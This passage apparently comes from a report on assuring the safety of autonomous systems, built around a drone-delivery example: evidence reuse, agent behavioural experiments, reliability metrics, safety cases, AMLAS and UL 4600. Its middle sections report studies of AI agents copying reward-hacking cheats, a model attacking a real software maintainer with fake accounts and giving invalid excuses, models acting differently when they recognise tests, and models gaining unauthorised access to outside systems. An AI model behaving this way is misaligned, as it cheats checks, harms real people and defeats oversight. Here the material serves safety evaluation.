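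Conservative Bayesian methods can carry over some of the old evidence if the assessor has reason to think the change did not increase the risk. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

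They leave software updates to future work, but Zhao and colleagues had already applied a similar method to new versions. In either case, hours logged on the old version count only to the extent that the assessor can justify believing the new one is no worse. For the delivery aircraft, engineers could support that belief by repeating the proofs about the agent, replaying every recorded encounter through the new software and confining the change to a small part of the program. Retraining the whole detector would make the belief much harder to defend. Regulators have not settled on a threshold for such changes, and the group that drafted the UN rules listed updates and their thresholds among its later tasks.

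In-service monitoring can restore some of the lost confidence or show that the original estimate was wrong. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) treats the figures in the original safety case as a prior, updates them with observations from operation and recalculates the overall risk. Suppose the delivery aircraft's detector missed 2 of 2,000 helicopters in tests, then misses 5 of the first 500 in service. Pooling the results gives 7 in 2,500, almost three times the original rate. With one conflict every 100 flight hours, the aircraft would fail to react about once in 36,000 hours instead of once in 100,000. The service rate alone is ten times the test rate, so the engineers should also check whether the tests resembled real flights.

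The operator would need an independent record, such as ground radar data, because the aircraft's own logs would show 495 successful detections and no misses.

Monitoring also allows a gradual start. Under Littlewood and Strigini's model of an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a chance of *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without one. After 30,000 hours without failure, the fleet has a 91% chance of completing the next 3,000 without one, but only a 50% chance of completing the next 30,000. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to expand a fleet in stages, based on such short-term predictions. The company might add two aircraft at a time over quiet suburbs, and open the route past the hospital helipad only after the fleet has flown enough hours without failure to justify it.

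## What does the experimental study of agent behaviour add?

Flight hours can show how often the delivery aircraft fails, but only for one version of its software in one kind of traffic. To predict what will happen when either changes, engineers need to know why the agent acts as it does. Researchers who study agents experimentally try to find out by changing an agent's circumstances and recording what it does differently. Much of their recent work concerns language-model agents, because nobody can look up the rules they follow.

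### From machine behaviour to behavioural tests

In 2019, Rahwan and colleagues called for a science of "machine behaviour" in an article of that name. *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, a 2025 survey, says they wanted researchers to study AI systems empirically, but describes such early papers as largely conceptual. The survey could draw on many later experiments with language models. It compares a model to a brain, which makes behaviour possible without determining it. The same model may act differently once developers give it a memory, tools or other agents to work with, so a test of the model alone can miss what the complete agent does.

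Cherep and colleagues focus on how to design the tests. They see behavioural tests as a complement to benchmarks, formal verification and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability can support strong claims about causes within the model, but these are difficult to generalise to what an agent will do in a new setting. A behavioural test might find a pattern, such as a tendency to book the first landing slot on a list, and interpretability researchers could then look for the mechanism. They consider benchmarks enough when the score measures the property people care about.

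They also define the case in which it does not. Let *M* be the score and *φ* a property such as the agent's strategy. If two agents *A* and *B* have

*M*(*A*) = *M*(*B*) but *φ*(*A*) ≠ *φ*(*B*),

the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds a measurement *T*, taken from the agents' actions, that differs whenever the property does:

*φ*(*A*) ≠ *φ*(*B*) → *T*(*A*) ≠ *T*(*B*)

No real test will meet this standard for every conceivable pair of agents. Researchers can only tell apart strategies they have thought of, so a good test starts from a guess about what the agent might be doing.

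### Two aircraft with perfect records

Engineers can tell the delivery aircraft that turns early from the one that relies on other traffic to move by flying both in a simulator, against traffic that gives way and against traffic that holds its course. The number of safe encounters might be:

| Other traffic | Aircraft that turns early | Aircraft that relies on others |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
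| Holds its course | 100 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

Only the behaviour of the other traffic differs between the rows. If the engineers had also reduced the visibility, they could not have told which change caused the failures. They need many encounters because the unsafe aircraft would have passed a single one more than a third of the time.

Similar experiments have exposed real differences between controllers. Cherep and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Raffin and colleagues compared learned locomotion controllers with a simple program that repeats a fixed rhythm and uses no sensors. The simple program was competitive on the usual benchmarks, and it kept working when noisy sensor readings made the learned controllers do much worse.

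Cherep's research group built software that intercepts web pages on their way to an agent and changes one feature at a time, such as a product's price or rating. In a shopping experiment, leading agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every feature the researchers changed. The same method could show whether the delivery aircraft's agent prefers a landing site because it suits the flight or because the service labels it "recommended".

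The order of an agent's actions can also reveal its strategy. In another of the group's experiments, some agents looked for the best option, and others settled for one that was good enough. Many relied on brittle rules of thumb, but these flaws did not always reduce the agents' payoffs. If the landing-site service lists the best slot first, an agent that books the first listed slot that falls within ten minutes does as well as one that compares every slot. The engineers can tell the two agents apart by shuffling the list.

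### Fifteen models, five runs of each task

A language-model agent may also behave differently when nobody has changed anything. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, such as refunds and booking changes.

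Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero where they could. Results can still vary at that setting, partly because a server's load affects how the server orders and rounds its calculations.

The researchers took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and divided them into twelve metrics:

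| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Compare the five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Response to tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, and compare the answer with the result |
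| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | Have a language model look for violations in the record of the task |

Calibration means that when an agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that it is more confident about its successes than about its failures. The Brier score combines the two.

To calculate outcome consistency, let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. The metric is the average, over all tasks, of

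(2*p* − 1)².

A task that the agent always solves or never solves contributes 1 to outcome consistency, and a task that it solves half the time contributes 0. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of all runs. One solves the same 80% of the tasks every time and never solves the others, so its outcome consistency is 1. The other solves every task in exactly four runs out of five, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

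The consistent agent is much easier to use safely. If all its failures involve a change of landing site, for example, the operator can leave those decisions to the person at the depot. The operator can't do this with the other agent, because it might fail at any kind of decision.

Five runs are few for this calculation. If the inconsistent agent had an independent 80% chance of success in each run, it would solve some tasks five times and others only three, and its expected score would be about 0.49 instead of 0.36. This metric is also only partly independent of accuracy, although the researchers describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with accuracy *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)², so one that succeeds in 95% of runs scores at least 0.81 however its failures are distributed.

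The main finding was that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although the models became much more accurate. The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers kept safety out of the average because good results on the other measures could hide a rare disaster.

The individual metrics varied more. Outcome consistency was low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but in different orders. Most handled tool faults and changed data formats well, yet many were sensitive to rewording of an instruction. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on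 GAIA, so an agent's confidence may be about right on average without showing which tasks a person should check. The newest models also broke fewer safety rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

The researchers tested agents on only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and for each benchmark they used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They acknowledge that other scaffolds could produce quite different results, that their choice of metrics was partly subjective, and that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy. The study also predates models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show that reliability is still improving slowly.

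Mistakes in a benchmark can distort several metrics at once. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers in the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 for their main results and compared them with the full set. On the 26 tasks, the agents' accuracy was significantly higher and their calibration was also better, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. With only 26 tasks, each one accounts for almost 4% of the accuracy score.

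The safety results depend on a language model's judgement, which may be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues list validation by people as future work. Engineers testing the delivery aircraft could start by having people grade a random sample of the records, including some in which the model found no violation. Grading only the records it flagged would reveal its false alarms but not the violations it missed.

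### How one accepted cheat spreads

An agent that is reliable alone may behave differently among other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this for reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent, and fixed the designs and predictions in advance.

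Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The rules forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and required them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code produce the wrong answer to pass the test. In most team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

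| What the agent saw | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem, plus a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A team's record with nothing in it, without that sentence | 6% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In the first team experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the opening round, before any teammate had submitted anything. The cause was the sentence about acceptance in the team instructions, not teamwork itself. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, they cheated too. Without it, agents in teams with an empty record cheated about as rarely as agents working alone.

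Teammates also had a large effect. When the record showed only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it showed an accepted cheat. Changing the label on the same cheat changed how many agents copied it. In one experiment, adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. This supports Vaid's explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. But many agents still copied rejected cheats, so the record probably also helped them cheat by showing them code that passed the test.

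Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the other agents. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid did not choose which agents would have cheating neighbours, apart from those next to the planted cheater. A problem that made cheating easy for one agent may have made it easy for its neighbours too.

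The effect did not appear on a second problem in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. How models compare may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

About 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Engineers therefore cannot use the percentages to predict what will happen at a landing site, but the results give them a reason to test agents together. If several delivery companies' agents can read a shared log of accepted slot requests, and one gets priority by falsely reporting a low battery, the others might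 do the same. A test with one agent and an empty log would not show whether they do. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and the landing-site service could check the battery claim before adding the request to the log.

Vaid's grading also shows why researchers should check their instruments. A program flagged possible cheats. Language models that did not know the experimental condition then read the flagged code and a random tenth of the rest. In the first experiment, 22% of the flags were false alarms. After Vaid revised the program, false alarms fell below 1% in the next six experiments.

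### Replaying an incident

Researchers can also study failures that have already happened. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, discovered that some agents in one of its cybersecurity tests with access to the open internet had acted against real people and organisations. They did so in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

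In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have attacked them because it mistook them for simulated people.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident:

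1. They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the malicious code. Software for long tasks routinely makes such summaries because a model can only handle a limited amount of text.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the response to every action, so nothing reached the internet.
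4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the scope of the task and whether it would harm a real person.

The additions changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but even after all 16 it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore reduced attacks much more than the evidence of harm did, but with only 25 runs, the true attack rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

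An examiner who only asked Mythos 5 questions would have missed the problem. The delivery aircraft's agent might likewise answer correctly that it may not enter closed airspace, then plan a route through it when a parcel is late. Engineers should test the agent by resuming a difficult flight from a saved point.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said this would harm real people. The finding depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

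Järviniemi and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. The models mentioned possible harm there in 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons for its actions than any other model. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because it had found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

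The researchers consider this evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reasons towards a conclusion that lets it continue. That interpretation needs some care, given a principle from the study of animals that Cherep and colleagues recall: behaviour should not be explained by higher mental faculties if lower ones are enough. Anthropic's training may simply have influenced the model's answers to direct questions more than its actions during long tasks, a possibility that Järviniemi and colleagues also raise. Either way, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning might accept a false excuse.

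### When an agent recognises the test

In the replay, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Models that notice this generally do not attack. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Better training could also explain Claude Opus 5.5's improvement, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better.

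A model that behaves well in a test it has recognised has shown that it can follow the rules. The test doesn't show whether it will follow them elsewhere, just as a driving test doesn't show whether a learner who keeps to the speed limit beside the examiner will do so when driving alone.

The same doubt affects encouraging results from developers. OpenAI based a test on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The improvement is large, but even 100 independent cases without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across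 settings, and advises readers to consider the findings on evaluation awareness too. AISI gives a similar warning about tests in which two Anthropic models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. An agent that breaks rules when it believes nothing is real could do harm if that belief is mistaken.

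Finding such incidents is difficult too. Anthropic found three of the four by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar severity. This was a useful check, but four incidents are too few to show what proportion the scan would miss. An operator could measure the proportion its own monitoring misses by adding simulated incidents to the records and counting how many the software finds.

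### From the laboratory to the hazard list

For a certifier, the experiments are most immediately useful as a source of hazards. Behavioural studies suggest some that do not appear in a list of broken parts. Each can also be turned into a test of the delivery aircraft:

| Finding | Possible hazard | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Agents copy accepted cheats | The agent copies another company's false battery report | Put a false report in a simulated log and count how often the agent copies it |
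| Correct answers do not guarantee correct actions | The agent knows that airspace is closed but enters it to save time | Resume a late flight near closed airspace |
| Rewording an instruction changes the result | The agent misunderstands a cancelled slot | Send the cancellation in many different wordings |

Such tests can also estimate how often a behaviour occurs. If the agent copied the false battery report in 6 of 200 independent runs, the rate would be 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. That estimate would apply only to the version of the model, the instructions and the kind of log used in the test. It would hold outside the test only if the agent behaves the same way when it does not suspect it is being tested.

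Rabanser and colleagues explain that more general claims are hard to make because classical reliability engineering requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, and language-model agents usually have none of these. The delivery aircraft's job is narrow, so its engineers can define a false battery report as a failure, take the mix of messages from the landing-site service's records and keep the model version fixed.

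Even then, the experiments would not provide a guarantee like that of the detection-range formula, which holds for every closing speed, because two hundred runs cannot cover every message another company's agent might send. If some response would be unacceptable even once, the engineers need a separate mechanism to prevent it, such as a simple program that reads the battery directly and blocks any request that misstates the charge.

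For failures that are tolerable at a low rate, an organisation could require minimum scores before it lets an agent work unattended, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest. The agent would have to meet all the minimums together, because an agent that fails every task still scores a perfect 1 for outcome consistency.

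## How are proofs, tests and experiments combined in a safety case?

The delivery aircraft's engineers might have a proof about its agent, flight-test results, a checked protocol for landing slots and experiments on its behaviour. Each supports a different statement about the aircraft, and none shows on its own that the aircraft is safe to operate. A safety case combines them into one argument that a certifier can examine. The new UN rules require a safety case for driverless vehicles. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before approval, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021).

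Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, links their spread to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil-platform fire of 1988, which led to recommendations that safety cases argue explicitly why a system is safe.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses no more than 3 aircraft in 1,000". Evidence is any record that supports the claim, such as the results of 2,000 test encounters. An argument explains why the evidence is good enough, for example, that the encounters covered all the permitted weather. Context specifies what the claim's words mean, including which version of the detector it covers and what counts as a miss.

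Most safety arguments make their conclusion likely but not certain, so they can have defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. One recorded miss would rebut the claim that the detector never misses a helicopter. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. If all 2,000 test encounters took place in summer, the detector may still work in winter, but the tests do not establish that it does. Winter flights with equally good results would remove this doubt.

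Engineers usually draw these arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations that date from the 1990s. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and the consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the current rules for GSN.

| Part of the safety case | GSN | CAE |
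|---|---|---|
| Statement to support | Goal | Claim |
| Reasoning that connects the support to the statement | Strategy, with a justification | Argument, with side claims |
| Test result, proof or other record | Solution | Evidence |
| Definitions and conditions | Context and assumptions | Mostly claims and side claims |
| Reason for doubt | Challenge, drawn with a dotted arrow | Defeater, in the newer Assurance 2.0 version |

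In GSN, a "solution" is a piece of evidence, which makes the term confusing. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that a side claim in CAE states the extra justification or assumption that a step in the argument needs. Hawkins thinks the existing notations already provide everything a good safety case requires, and that engineers would gain more from using them better than from inventing new ones.

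### A safety case for the delivery aircraft

The top of the aircraft's safety case might look like this:

- Claim 1: The aircraft is acceptably safe for delivering parcels from this depot.
  - Context: the design and software version, the approved area and weather, the authority's limits on risk, and the hazard log, which lists the known hazards.
  - Strategy: deal with each hazard in the log.
    - Claim 1.1: The aircraft keeps clear of other aircraft, in flight and on the pad.
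    - Claim 1.2: The aircraft does not come down on people.
    - Claim 1.3: The aircraft does not drop its parcel on anyone.

The engineers could place five items under claim 1.1:

| Item | Claim it supports | Assumption it leaves open | Who can produce it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the agent's decisions | If the agent believes there is a conflict, it switches to avoid mode within one second | The agent's beliefs about traffic are correct | Software engineers with access to the agent's code | A fault in the model checker that hides a violation |
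| Detection rate: 2 misses in 2,000 test encounters | The detector misses no more than 3 aircraft in 1,000 | The test encounters resemble those in service | A flight-test team separate from the detector's developers | A type of aircraft that the tests left out |
| Protocol check | No two aircraft ever hold the same landing slot | The service and every aircraft follow the checked protocol | The landing site and the aircraft makers together | The service restarts and loses its record of a confirmed slot |
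| Behavioural finding: no descent without a slot in 300 simulated late flights | The language-model agent orders such a descent on no more than 1% of late flights | The agent behaves the same way outside the simulator | Researchers who study agents experimentally | Signs that the agent recognised the simulator |
| Monitoring duty | If the detector does worse in service than in tests, the operator finds out and restricts flights | The operator's tracking data shows all nearby aircraft | The operator | A close encounter that the tracking data does not show |

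The claim about the detector allows three misses in 1,000, although the tests found only one. The tests recorded just two misses in total, so the true rate could plausibly be three times as high as the measured one, and a safety case should state the rate that the evidence can rule out. The behavioural finding is also not enough on its own, because a 1% chance of descending onto an occupied pad is far too high. The developers also need a simple program that blocks any descent without a confirmed slot, and the experiment shows roughly how often that program will have to act.

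None of these five items shows that the aircraft can get out of the way in time once it starts to turn. In GSN, the engineers would add that claim and mark it with a diamond to show that it still needs support. A reviewer could then see the gap without reading the test reports.

Hawkins recommends separating three kinds of argument. The risk argument covers only what could cause or prevent a hazard, such as the detector's miss rate. Confidence arguments give reasons to trust parts of the risk argument, such as the test team's qualifications. Operational arguments cover what has to happen in service, such as the monitoring duty. Safety cases often mix all three, which makes them long and hides the main reasoning.

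### When two items share a false assumption

The detection tests and the monitoring duty seem to offset each other's weaknesses. If the tests were too easy, monitoring should reveal the detector's true performance within a year or two.

But suppose the test team hired aircraft that broadcast their positions, and used the broadcasts to check what the detector had seen. The operator's tracking data comes from a receiver that picks up the same kind of broadcast. Both pieces of evidence then depend on the assumption that every aircraft the drone meets will broadcast its position, but some gliders and older light aircraft do not.

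If the drone has one conflict every 100 flight hours and the detector misses 3 aircraft in 1,000, the drone fails to react about once in 33,000 hours. Now let one conflict in ten involve an aircraft that does not broadcast, and let the detector miss a fifth of those, because its developers never trained it on gliders. The overall miss rate becomes

0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0227,

and the drone fails to react about once in 4,400 hours. The operator's records would still show three misses in 1,000, since the missed gliders do not appear in the tracking data either.

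Claim 1.1 has failed even though the proof is valid, the protocol prevents double bookings and the test team reported its results accurately. The proof does not prevent this failure because the agent never believes there is a glider. To repair the argument, the engineers could test the detector on gliders and the operator could monitor flights with ground radar. The engineers could have found the problem on paper by writing the assumption about broadcasts once and linking it to every item that depends on it.

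### AMLAS for learned components

The detector needs its own, more detailed argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method, developed at York, for building one. Developers may have to return to earlier stages when a later one goes badly.

| Stage | Evidence | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
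| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, with descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Report other aircraft by 1,200 m |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, with a review or simulation to show that they are the right ones | No more than 3 misses in 1,000, including in haze |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, a log of how the team collected and altered the data, and checks on the result | Enough pictures of gliders, with accurate labels |
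| 4. Learning | A log of design decisions, and results on the developers' own test data | Why the team chose this network and this alarm threshold |
| 5. Verification | Tests or formal proofs by people independent of the developers | Gliders against a low sun, seen through a dirty lens |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests, and plans for monitoring the assumptions | Repeat the tests on the aircraft's own computer |

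Much of this resembles EASA's process for learned components. AMLAS adds an argument template at every stage, which the team fills in to show what each record is meant to prove. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that the full process yields 34 pieces of safety evidence.

At the data stage, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate completeness with a detector for 43 types of road sign. Combining the sign types with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction gives 16,856 combinations. Few teams could photograph every combination, but a team can list the missing ones and explain why each gap is acceptable. Accuracy depends partly on who labels the images. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30% fewer errors after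 three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

For verification, a separate team looks for realistic images that will make the detector fail, and hides them from the developers. If the developers saw a picture of a glider the detector had missed, they could train it to recognise that picture without teaching it to recognise gliders in general.

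AMLAS accepts tests, formal proofs or both at this stage, and the team must justify the assumptions behind each. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) suggest proving how much simulated fog a sign detector can tolerate before it misclassifies any of the verification images. If the simulated fog is realistic, a safety engineer learns more from this than from a limit on changes to individual pixels.

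AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. If the engineers were wrong to ask for 1,200 metres, even a perfect AMLAS argument would support the wrong requirement. Paterson and colleagues therefore want developers to combine AMLAS with guidance on the whole system. They also say that nobody has settled how to define precise safety metrics for machine learning components, or how to justify the choice of data on safety grounds.

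Researchers, including some of its developers, have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts and medical decisions, which shows that people can use it but not that it prevents accidents. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises it for relying on manual work and concentrating on development. The 2025 version of AMLAS covers monitoring in service more fully. AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to software that learns by trial and error.

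### UL 4600 for the whole system

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), mainly concerns vehicles that operate without human supervision, though UL says it can also apply to light uncrewed aircraft. The standard lists topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity, developers' software tools and the product's life from design to disposal. Its lists of prompts help engineers notice omissions, but UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

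For each hazard, the developer has to explain how the system responds and supply evidence. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard, gives the example of a self-driving truck with mud on a sensor. The safety case would describe how the truck detects and handles the problem, what timing is assumed, which tests, simulations or road data support the explanation, and what risk remains.

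UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk or a pass mark. Two companies could therefore both comply while accepting very different risks, and an authority would still have to decide whether each product may operate. The standard also leaves out the risks of human supervision. The delivery aircraft's engineers would need other guidance to argue that one person can watch twelve aircraft and recall the right one in time.

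An independent assessor must check the safety case but may work for the developer. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that this assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts on the development team assess the technical details. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but a certifier who wants an outside opinion on the detector tests would have to ask for it separately.

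Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks, bases its safety case framework on UL 4600. The BUILD America 250 Act, a US bill, would require makers of autonomous trucks to argue that their trucks are at least as safe as ordinary ones.

### Bias, paperwork and false precision

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) makes this confirmation bias a central objection to safety cases. For example, a team could write a persuasive argument that an aircraft detector is safe without asking how it would respond to a glider.

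Eliminative argumentation tries to correct this by having engineers list reasons why a claim might be false. Their confidence in the claim grows as they eliminate those reasons. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, likewise has developers search for defeaters, or doubts about the argument, and write countercases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the finished safety case also records the defeaters and the answers to them, so a reviewer can see which doubts the developers considered.

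Hawkins would have developers search for challenges at every level of the argument, before independent review. In a worked example about an insulin pump, the hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The search adds a fourth hazard, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials, which was known from experience with earlier pumps. The developers add it to the log and have to support a new claim about it.

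Independent reviewers can raise doubts the developers never had, but they may also come to share the developers' outlook. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, it does not also badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft. The question is fair, since no method of certification is immune, but it is a weak defence of safety cases because a document written to persuade is more open to the bias than a fixed test is.

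The second objection is that a safety case can become mere paperwork. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and was lost with all 14 people on board. The fire started when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

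The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says that the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. It leaves out Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the review recommended shorter documents, written in-house and renamed "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety. Hawkins adds that developers should write the argument while they can still change the design. If the delivery aircraft's engineers noticed the problem with gliders only after building the fleet, they would be under much more pressure to explain it away.

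Numbers can also make a weak argument look strong. Suppose claim 1.1 depends on all five items under it, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the combined confidence is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If they all come from one shared assumption, it is 95%. Without knowing how the doubts are related, the assessor can say only that it is between 75% and 95%. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study of more elaborate methods, found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. The techniques' inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled test.

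One alternative is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means that engineers have resolved eight of ten defeaters. The count does not show how serious the remaining two are. One could be a misprint in a test report and the other a detector that fails to detect gliders. Engineers could also turn 8|10 into 10|12 just by splitting one resolved defeater into three. The count is useful for tracking unfinished work but gives little information about safety.

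Assurance 2.0 permits numerical estimates but does not reduce confidence to a single measurement. Assessors look at how well the argument supports the claim, what defeaters the developers have found and what doubts remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that developers must defeat each defeater, mitigate it or have it accepted as a residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and they can do none of these, the case has failed. Under this framework, the people responsible for the system decide which doubts are significant.

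### Do safety cases make systems safer?

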